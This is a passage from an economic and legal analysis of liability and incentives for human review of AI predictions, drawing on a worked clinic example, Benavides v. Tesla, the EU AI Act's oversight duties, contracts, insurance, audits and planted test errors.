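In the United States, a clinician who follows a wrong AI prediction may be liable for malpractice. The patient has to show that the clinician took less care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. A clinician who uses AI still owes the patient a duty of care, but courts have not yet settled how far the clinician may rely on a prediction.

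Custom matters a great deal in malpractice cases. A clinician who skips reviewing favourable predictions is easy to criticise unless most of her colleagues skip it too, in which case she can say that she followed common practice. If tools become clearly better than clinicians at some diagnoses, the law may also come to expect clinicians to follow them, and one who overrode a correct prediction would have to justify doing so.

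Even a clear duty to review may leave the clinic with a small α. In the running case, acting on an unreviewed prediction causes an average of €400 in harm. Suppose a documented review would always protect the clinic from a malpractice claim, but only one in five of the patients it injures without review would sue and win. The review would save the clinic €80 in expected damages. A clinic that considered only money would skip a €100 review, even though skipping it would be negligent.

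Patients can also bring product claims against the vendor under state law, usually for a defective design or a failure to warn. Some states have not settled whether software counts as a product. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most states apply the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient. Telling clinicians to review every prediction may therefore protect an American vendor from a failure-to-warn claim, but not from a design claim.

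Two bills in Congress would move the operator's share of liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from civil claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and the professional alone would be liable for the harm. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would give victims a stronger claim against vendors by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue developers under federal law.

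A narrower Florida bill by state senator Tom Leek would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances, Electrek reports. The bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, but senators can file it again.

### A jury divides the fault

The Florida bill overlapped with arguments in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a jury divided the fault between an operator and a vendor. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo beside their parked SUV, killing Benavides Leon.

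The victims had no part in operating the car, so the case is closer to the clinic's than earlier Autopilot trials were. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the plaintiff had been driving after drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. McGee was supervising a moving car rather than reviewing a prediction before acting, but he too was supposed to catch the system's errors.

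In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla. The plaintiffs had criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for doing too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla may therefore be liable partly because it failed to keep the driver attentive. By the same reasoning, a patient could blame a clinical tool's vendor for a design that lets clinicians approve predictions without looking at them.

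McGee's α may not be the 0.67 it appears to be, because the verdict does not establish what he paid. He was not a defendant at the trial. He had settled separately with the plaintiffs, and he paid what that settlement required before any jury had fixed his share of the fault.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla puts its share of the compensatory damages at $42.3 million (Tesla, 2025). If that share is 33%, the total harm is about $128 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so under the verdict Tesla alone owes more than the harm from the crash. Tesla argues that it owes nothing. Failing that, it argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its compensatory damages, and that the US Constitution caps them at the amount of its compensatory damages.

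| Outcome for Tesla | Tesla pays | Share of the total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $242.3 million | 189% |
| Punitive damages limited to three times its compensatory share | $169.2 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages equal to its compensatory share | $84.6 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $42.3 million | 33% |
| No liability | $0 | 0% |

In the first three rows, the driver's 67% and Tesla's payment add up to more than the harm. Punitive damages can therefore give both sides a strong reason to take care, which an ordinary division of damages cannot. But nobody can rely on them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, says that Florida courts have "all but eliminated" them in car-defect cases. It also points out that the plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

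Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In the models' terms, they are arguing that the operator had overestimation bias. This bias lets vendors charge more, but liability for misleading customers about safety would give them a reason to correct it. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when Tesla was blaming the crash on the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

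The outcome would probably be different under the EU directive. If a court found that a defect contributed to the crash, the manufacturer would owe the victims all their compensation, and the driver's 67% would matter only if the manufacturer then tried to recover money from him.

### Systems that nobody has to review

Vendor liability reduces human review least when the operator has no review step to skip. For example, Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The company says that in 2018 LumineticsCore became the first AI system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration to make a diagnosis at the point of care without a physician's oversight. A primary care clinic can use it without an eye specialist, so the clinic may have nobody who can judge whether the diagnosis is right.

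The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Digital Diagnostics (2023) announced that its founder, Michael Abràmoff, had co-written a paper on liability for such systems, but the paper does not itself commit the company to pay for harm. If the vendor does take on all liability for wrong diagnoses, the clinic's α for those errors is zero. The contract would have to say so, and it might still leave the clinic liable for a poor image or a missed referral.

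The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach to automated cars, but for criminal offences instead of damages. Its *Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and could take control while an authorised system is driving. This person is not criminally liable for how the system drives. The immunity ends if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also does not cover leaving the car parked illegally, failing to pay a toll, or deliberately tampering with the car to use the system where it is not authorised.

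These sections were not in force when the Act became law, and an official copy from August 2024 still marked them as prospective. Once they apply, the user will be able to avoid prosecution without watching the system constantly, but she will have to respond when it signals her to take over, much as a clinician might review only the predictions that a tool flags. If she claims the immunity in court, she will have to prove that the time for taking over had not run out, so the case could depend on the car's records.

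The immunity from prosecution reduces d, the loss that the operator bears regardless of who pays the damages. It does not set α, because it does not determine who compensates the victim. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

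The table places these arrangements on the scale before any private contract or insurance changes them.

| Arrangement | Operator's share of damages (α) | Why the share may be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU, defective tool, patient claims against the vendor | 0 | The vendor may recover from a careless clinic under national law |
| EU, defective tool that the clinic built itself | 1 | The clinic is also the vendor |
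| Negligent clinic, tool without a defect | Up to 1 | Some injured patients never claim, and negligence is hard to prove |
| Careful clinic, tool without a defect | 0 | The patient usually bears the loss, so the vendor pays nothing either |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 0.67 on the jury's division of fault | The driver's settlement determined what he paid |
| LumineticsCore | 0 if the vendor accepts all liability | The contract determines what it accepts |
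| UK user-in-charge | Not set by the immunity | The insurer may claim against whoever was responsible |

For most operators, α therefore depends on whether a court thinks they were careful enough. Operators have to decide whether to review a prediction before they know what the court will conclude.

### How contracts move the burden

A contract between the vendor and the clinic can reverse these positions without changing what the patient receives. The EU directive forbids vendors to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, but it does not stop a vendor and a clinic from agreeing which of them will ultimately bear the cost. If the clinic promises to indemnify the vendor, the patient can collect €40,000 from the vendor, which can then recover it from the clinic. The clinic's α rises from 0 to 1, although the law still appears to make the vendor pay.

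If a vendor indemnifies a clinic and a patient wins a malpractice claim, the clinic pays the patient and the vendor repays the clinic. Some indemnities, such as Microsoft's for copyright claims, apply only if the customer meets certain conditions. Unless a full indemnity requires the clinic to review the AI's predictions, the clinic bears none of the damages, even if its staff skipped that review.

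A vendor's terms may state that the tool only supports decisions and that the clinician is responsible for every decision. A patient who never agreed to those terms can generally still claim against the vendor. But if the patient claims against the clinic, which did agree to them, the disclaimer may prevent the clinic from recovering any of the loss from the vendor.

A cap limits the total that one side has to pay the other, often to a year's fees. Its effect on review depends on whether damages are likely to reach the cap. Suppose a vendor promises to repay a clinic's damages up to €20,000 a year, and the clinic makes 1,000 favourable predictions with the 99% accurate tool. Without review, it injures ten patients on average and owes €400,000. With review, it injures five and owes €200,000. The vendor pays €20,000 in either case, so the clinic keeps the whole €200,000 saving. It will spend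 up to €175 per review, the same as if the vendor had promised nothing.

If the cap were €1 million, the vendor would pay for every injury whether or not the clinic reviewed the predictions, so the clinic would have no financial reason to review them. A low cap therefore preserves the incentive to review better than a high one. The average share can be misleading because the decision to review depends on who will pay for the next injury.

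The contract could also charge the clinic for each review it skips. In the running case, a blood test that always revealed the danger would prevent €400 of harm on average, so the charge might be €400 for each test left out. The laboratory's records would show which tests the clinic had done. However, Bauer explains that since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English courts have refused to enforce a payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. He says American law does not give that wider interest the same role. Because a €400 charge matches the expected harm, it would be easier to defend than one of €40,000.

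### Insurance can undo operator liability

A clinic that is liable for all the harm may still pay for very little of it if it has insurance. Suppose its policy covers malpractice damages above a deductible of €4,000 per claim. The clinic then pays only €4,000 for a €40,000 injury, so its α is 0.1 instead of 1, and the most it will spend on a review falls from €175 to €10. Because the insurer pays the rest, the clinic's incentive to review is almost as weak as under vendor liability.

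Premiums that rise after a claim can restore some of the incentive to review. If each claim raises the clinic's later premiums by a total of €12,000, an injury costs it €16,000 altogether. Its α rises to 0.4, and it will spend up to €55 on a review. A premium that is the same for every clinic has no such effect.

Insurers can also withdraw cover. Bauer refers to exclusions for generative AI that began in January 2026. Such an exclusion may not apply to a tool that only classifies patients, but if it did, the clinic in the example would again bear the full €40,000, or as much as it could afford. If a vendor loses cover, its promise to accept liability is worth no more than its own capital. After a series of injuries, a clinic that relied on a small vendor's indemnity might have to pay most of the damages itself.

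To reduce claims, an insurer could offer lower premiums to clinics that can prove they check AI predictions, but it would find it as hard as a court does to tell whether staff used their own judgment.

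## What should a law that requires human review demand?

A law can also require human oversight, instead of relying on damages, contracts or insurance premiums to encourage it. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and the operator is the "deployer", and each has duties.

### What the AI Act requires

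The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Vendors must enable these people to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise they are free to organise their own resources and activities.

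Neither article requires anyone to review every prediction. The closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the operator acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A clinical tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall into the later group. The European Parliament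 and Council said one reason for the changes was that technical standards were late. They also softened a separate training duty, so companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Some tools may escape the oversight duties. A system in an Annex III field does not count as high-risk if the vendor concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks this conclusion before the system goes on sale, and that people may rely too much even on a tool that is only meant to support them. A vendor could avoid the duties by pointing to a human review that hardly anyone carries out.

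### A person with no reason to review

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* criticises laws like the AI Act for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. Bauer reads Article 14 as more demanding, because the person must be able to override the output. But the clinician's cut-off, (1 − φ)(1 − v)(αh − vw), is the same on either reading, because it doesn't depend on whether she is present, trained or authorised to override the output. If the vendor pays for all the harm, the cut-off is −€25 in the running case, or zero if she can decide freely after the review. Either way, she skips a review that costs €100.

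Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The Act gives the clinician two of them, power and knowledge, and its requirement of support may help her meet the third, staying attentive. It does much less to meet the fourth, which is that she wants to use her power and knowledge.

Warning the operator about automation bias helps only if the clinic pays for some of the harm. When the vendor pays, the operator skips the review even if she knows exactly how accurate the tool is.

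Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that vendors will simply tell people that automation bias exists. They argue that this would not be enough, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. They also point out that both the vendor's interface and the workload set by the operator contribute to the bias, yet the Act mentions it only in the vendor's duties. They would read Article 26 as giving operators a matching duty.

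A requirement to employ a reviewer can still lower the cost of a review. If the clinic has to pay someone to stay with the tool all day and she has no other work, each review may cost it €20 instead of €100. A clinic that pays for half the harm has a cut-off of €75, so it would now have its predictions reviewed. Under vendor liability, the clinic would not pay even €20 for a review, because the vendor pays for the harm.

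### What each remedy changes

The table compares six remedies for a clinic that uses a 99% accurate tool and skips a €100 review. In the row on detection, "review" means checking the prediction, for example with a blood test. In the other rows, it means making a judgment about the treatment, unless the row mentions checking.

| Remedy | What it changes | Vendor pays for all the harm | Operator pays for half |
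|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper review | Review cost | Still skips | Reviews once the cost falls to €75 |
| Better detection | Share of errors that a check catches | Still skips | Checks once it would catch two thirds of errors |
| Review of selected cases | Error rate among the cases to review | Still skips | Reviews the selected cases if errors are common enough among them |
| Larger operator share | Liability share | Reviews at a share of 0.625 | Reviews at a share of 0.625 |
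| Audits with penalties | Cost of skipping | Reviews if the expected penalty is €125 | Reviews if the expected penalty is €25 |
| Planted errors with penalties | Cost of missing an error | Checks if the penalty is large enough | Checks at a smaller penalty |

The first three remedies make review more worth the effort, but they cannot motivate an operator who has no reason to review. Htin would require operators to use displays that show when an AI is unsure and which data it relied on. These displays may well make review easier and better, and experiments suggest that people with something to gain from being right would then review more.

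Htin also describes "friction roles", which deliberately slow the person down. A judge might have to write down her reasoning before she sees an AI's risk score, and the system would prompt her to reconcile the two if they differed. This stops her from starting by copying the score, but she can still write one vague sentence. Friction therefore makes careless approval slower but doesn't make careful thought more rewarding.

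### Auditing reviews

Suppose a regulator audits a random sample of the clinic's favourable predictions and fines the clinic for each review the clinician skipped. The expected penalty for skipping a review is the chance of an audit times the fine. The clinic can avoid this penalty by reviewing, so the penalty adds to the cut-off.

Under vendor liability, the cut-off starts at −€25, so the expected penalty has to reach €125 before the clinician does a €100 review. If the regulator audits 2% of cases, the fine must be €6,250. The fine falls to €1,250 if the clinic pays for half the harm, and no fine is needed if it pays for 62.5%. A regulator can therefore use smaller fines where operators pay some of the damages.

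The size of the fine depends on whether the regulator wants the clinician only to review the prediction or also to act on her review. Of the €125, €100 covers the review and €25 covers the average earnings the clinic gives up by acting on it. A fine of €5,000 would be enough to get the clinician to review, but she would have no financial reason to refuse a treatment afterwards, so the clinic would spend €100 per patient and make the same decisions as before.

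Damages deter skipping less as a tool improves, but audit penalties keep their effect because the clinic pays for skipping a review whether or not the prediction was wrong. As a result, penalties can enforce reviews that aren't worth doing. With a 99.5% accurate tool, an expected penalty of €112.50 is enough to make the clinician do a review that costs €100 but is worth only €87.50 to society. A regulator that never revisits its fine may end up paying for audits that enforce such reviews.

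At 99% accuracy, each extra review is worth €75 to society after subtracting the cost of the review, so auditing 2% of cases is worthwhile only if each audit costs less than €3,750.

The calculation also assumes that auditors can tell whether a review took place, but they will make mistakes if they work from time stamps. Suppose they identify 60% of skipped reviews and wrongly accuse the clinician in 10% of the cases she did review. Reviewing then lowers her chance of being fined in an audit by only 50 percentage points, so the fine has to double to €12,500. A clinic that reviews everything would still pay an average of €25 per prediction in undeserved fines.

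### Planting errors

If an auditor looks at paperwork, the clinic will produce that paperwork as cheaply as it can. Suppose a full check costs €100 and catches 80% of wrong predictions, while a quick look costs €5 and catches 10%. Both produce the same signed form, so a fine for a missing form, however large, only gets the clinic to take the quick look. When the vendor pays for the harm, the clinic has no financial reason to act even on the few errors it finds.

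A regulator could instead plant false "safe" predictions, as an employer might to keep staff alert, and fine the clinic for each one its reviewers miss. Signing a form would no longer protect the clinic, because it could avoid the fine only by catching the error.

If one favourable prediction in 100 is planted, the full check reduces the clinic's chance of a fine by 0.7 percentage points per prediction compared with the quick look. It costs €95 more and loses the clinic about €35 in earnings, because it stops more treatments that really are dangerous. Under vendor liability, a fine of about €18,600 is enough to make the full check cheaper. If one prediction in 20 is planted, about €3,700 is enough, but the clinic spends five times as much time on invented cases.

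A clinician cannot tell an error planted to test her from a real one, so she has to act on every error she finds. An audit of paperwork does not make her do this.

The reviewer could also pass every test by refusing every treatment. The clinic would not want this, since it earns €5,000 from an average treatment, but an employee on a fixed salary might prefer refusing treatments to risking a fine. The test should therefore also count the correct predictions that she rejects. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the AI Act could have a similar effect. Because it names only automation bias, vendors may design systems that encourage people to override too many predictions, which would harm operators and the people whose cases they decide.

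Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is a missing allergy warning, clinicians will learn to look for missing allergy warnings.

The method works only when the right answer is known, and questions of fairness may not have one. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose vendor considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the vendor's threshold. The person overseeing the tool may still find the result fair, because she has to apply EU discrimination law and the vendor's threshold does not bind her. A regulator could hardly fine her for missing an error before someone had decided whether the result was unfair.

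### How large a penalty will a court enforce?

Under vendor liability, the vendor has its own reason to run these audits. Each review saves the vendor €200 in expected damages and costs the clinic only €125, including lost earnings. Both would gain if the vendor cut its price by, say, €150 for each favourable prediction, and the clinic promised to review those predictions and pay a charge for every review it skipped. But a court may refuse to enforce a large charge.

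In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer argues that this limit could decide whether human oversight of AI survives. In his model, a seller claims to have capable people who can step in when its AI fails, but customers cannot tell whether this is true. The seller can convince them by promising to pay if the AI fails and nobody fixes the work, because a seller without capable people would have to pay too often.

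The seller has to promise to pay more than the customer's loss, because the customer can't prove every failure. Suppose the customer could normally prove 85% of failures, but the AI that checks the work shares a base model, and therefore some errors, with the AI that produced it, which reduces the provable failures by 40%. The customer can then prove 51% of failures (0.85 × 0.60), so the seller has to promise at least 1.96 times the loss (1/0.51).

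American courts generally limit such payments to compensation for the loss, so in the model the promise never works there. English courts also consider the customer's wider legitimate interests, and Bauer supposes they might count preserving human oversight as such an interest, but only where a promise could show that the capability exists. The argument is then circular, because courts enforce large promises only if those promises work, which requires people to expect enforcement. In his calibration for England, expectations that start above about 1.77 times the loss rise to four times the loss, and those that start lower fall to compensation alone.

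He adds that a lack of insurance can push the legal limit below this threshold. If sellers are unable to pay 1.77 times the loss for a long enough period, courts see no working promises to protect, and the limit stays low even after insurance returns.

Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest this argument depends on, and he accepts that one contrary ruling would defeat the model in that jurisdiction. The figure of four comes from a case about default interest on a loan. By his own account, the parties can also avoid the ceiling simply by rewriting the penalty as a price adjustment, which the rule does not cover.

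The ceiling applies to contracts, not to public fines. Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the oversight duties. Public fines must also be proportionate, but the rules on contractual penalties do not limit them. The model therefore does not imply that a regulator's fine must stay below some multiple of the loss.

It does show a difficulty for vendors that run their own audits. A skipped review causes €200 of expected harm in the running case. The next table treats this as the vendor's loss and shows how often the vendor would have to audit at different ceilings. An audit that costs more than the amount in the last column would use up everything society gains from the extra reviews.

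| Highest enforceable charge | Multiple of the loss | Share of cases to audit | Most an audit can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 1 | 62.5% | €120 |
| €800 | 4 | 15.6% | €480 |
| €6,250 | 31 | 2% | €3,750 |

If a second clinician has to repeat the €100 review to check the first one's work, auditing barely pays for itself at the lowest ceiling. A public regulator that can impose larger fines doesn't need to audit as often.

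### Reviewing fewer cases

Reviewing only the riskiest cases avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose again that a 99% accurate tool flags a tenth of its favourable predictions, and that all its mistakes are among them. The clinician then reviews only 100 of every 1,000 predictions. She prevents the same five injuries, and the reviews cost €10,000 instead of €100,000.

The charge for a skipped review can also fall, from €6,250 to €1,750, because the 20 audits that covered 2% of all cases now cover 20% of the flagged ones. This is true even though, under vendor liability, the expected penalty for skipping a flagged case must rise to €350 because each review is more likely to stop a profitable treatment. The new charge is less than the €2,000 of expected harm from skipping review of a flagged case, so even a court that allowed only compensation could enforce it.

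Sterz and colleagues suggest that a technique called conformal prediction could select the cases a person reviews. The AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Research they cite found that, for certain tasks, people and AI together made more accurate decisions when the person had to choose from the set.

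No real tool will flag all its mistakes. If half of them were outside the flagged tenth of cases, reviewing an unflagged case would be worth about €97, slightly less than the review costs. The clinic should still review a small random sample of unflagged cases, because otherwise nobody would notice if the flags stopped working. Article 14 seems to allow this, since it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

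### The case for dropping the requirement

If a tool is accurate enough, even a careful review of every case wastes money. At 99.9% accuracy, a review that costs €100 is worth only €17.50. A vendor that pays for all the harm still has a reason to improve the tool, and De Chiara and colleagues find that vendor liability is the best rule once the baseline technology is good enough. The law could then let the clinic rely on the tool, as it already does with some autonomous diagnostic systems.

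A requirement that people cannot fulfil may also do harm. Htin gives the example of an AI that finds tumours from patterns in the pixels that no clinician can see. Verifying the result would take a clinician practically endless effort, so a law that required it would in effect require her to fail. If a patient were then injured, the clinician would be the obvious person to blame.

The argument for dropping the review requirement holds only if the tool is accurate for this clinic's patients and the vendor can pay. Dropping it would also injure more patients: at 99.5% accuracy, five in 1,000 are injured without review and 2.5 with it. Someone who thinks an injury does more than €40,000 of harm would keep the requirement for longer.

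Some other objections do not depend on the price of an injury. One is that people have a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make what Article 22 treats as an automated decision.

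This is a serious problem for a bank whose staff approve every score, however accurate the scores are and whoever pays for mistakes. A signature from someone who never looked at the application does little to protect the borrower's right. A human decision on request would protect her better, and the bank would have to spend time only on the people who asked. Article 26 would help by requiring operators to tell people when a high-risk system in an Annex III field makes or assists with a decision about them. People who do not realize the decision was wrong would still be unlikely to ask.

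Some harms also never lead to damages. The EU's product liability rules exclude discrimination, privacy breaches and pure economic loss, so a vendor may pay little in damages when its tool wrongly refuses loans. Suppose a mistake does €40,000 of harm, but the borrower can recover only €10,000. If nobody reviews the tool's refusals, raising their accuracy from 98% to 99% saves the vendor an average of €100 per refusal, instead of the €400 it would save if it paid for all the harm. Vendor liability then fails to produce a tool accurate enough to make review unnecessary. For harms like these, the case for dropping the review requirement is weak unless a regulator tests the tool.

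### Shared errors and lost skills

When hundreds of clinics use the same tool, one bad update can injure patients in all of them. A second AI may not catch the error. Bauer cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models. On one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A human reviewer may be a more independent check.

Operators can find a shared error without reviewing every prediction. Suppose 100 clinics each receive 1,000 favourable predictions a month, and an update makes one prediction in 1,000 dangerously wrong. If each clinic carefully reviews a random 2%, and a review catches 80% of errors, a single clinic has a 1.6% chance of finding the fault within a month, but the 100 clinics together have about an 80% chance. A month of these reviews costs €200,000, while the fault does up to €4 million of harm a month.

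Each clinic gains very little from its own 20 reviews because most of the benefit goes to patients elsewhere, so even a clinic that paid for every injury to its own patients would review too few cases. A law could require clinics to review the sample, or a vendor that pays for every injury could pay them to do it. The clinics must also report what they find. Article 26 requires operators to inform the vendor and the authorities when they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, and Htin would add a central database that includes near misses.

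People who stop reviewing may also lose the ability to do it. Before the Act became law, the European Parliament warned in an opinion, which Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that people who trust an AI more than themselves miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. Bauer likewise assumes that people gradually lose the ability to step in when the AI is good. In the clinic, reviews would catch fewer errors each year and take longer, so a clinic that dropped them because the tool was excellent might be unable to resume them when the tool got worse.

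This is a good reason to keep people in practice, but that takes far fewer cases than full review. Reviewing 20 cases per 1,000 predictions would cost €2,000. Htin proposes training in which staff face simulated failures, and compares it with American railway rules that require training on the limits of automation. Planted errors could give staff practice and also test them. The number of cases a reviewer needs to stay competent has to be measured, and it probably differs between reading scans and assessing loans.

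### Evidence before a requirement

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges the assumption that people can do what these laws require. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can reliably improve on an AI's decisions. Requiring oversight may therefore mainly make a flawed system look acceptable. Green argues for institutional oversight, in which an institution must have evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so.

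Articles 14 and 26 mostly require an operator to show that it chose suitable people and supported them, whereas Green's approach would require somebody to show that those people catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly suggest that the best standard could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They doubt that lawmakers would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system, and propose that technical standards at least refer to the latest research. Clinics that use the same tool in a similar way could share the cost of a test.

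The results would help show whether review is worth its cost. If a tool is 99% accurate and checking each favourable prediction costs €100, review is worthwhile when it catches at least 29% of the errors. If reviewers also reject one correct prediction in 100, they have to catch about 43% to make up for the useful treatments that patients lose. At 99.5% accuracy and with no wrong rejections, the threshold is 57%.

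Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic than Green. They describe the evidence as mixed and point to cases where human operators caught automated systems' errors. A test could therefore justify review in one hospital department and not in another. With a 99.9% accurate tool, however, a check that caught every error would be worth €35, so no test result could justify spending €100 to check each prediction.
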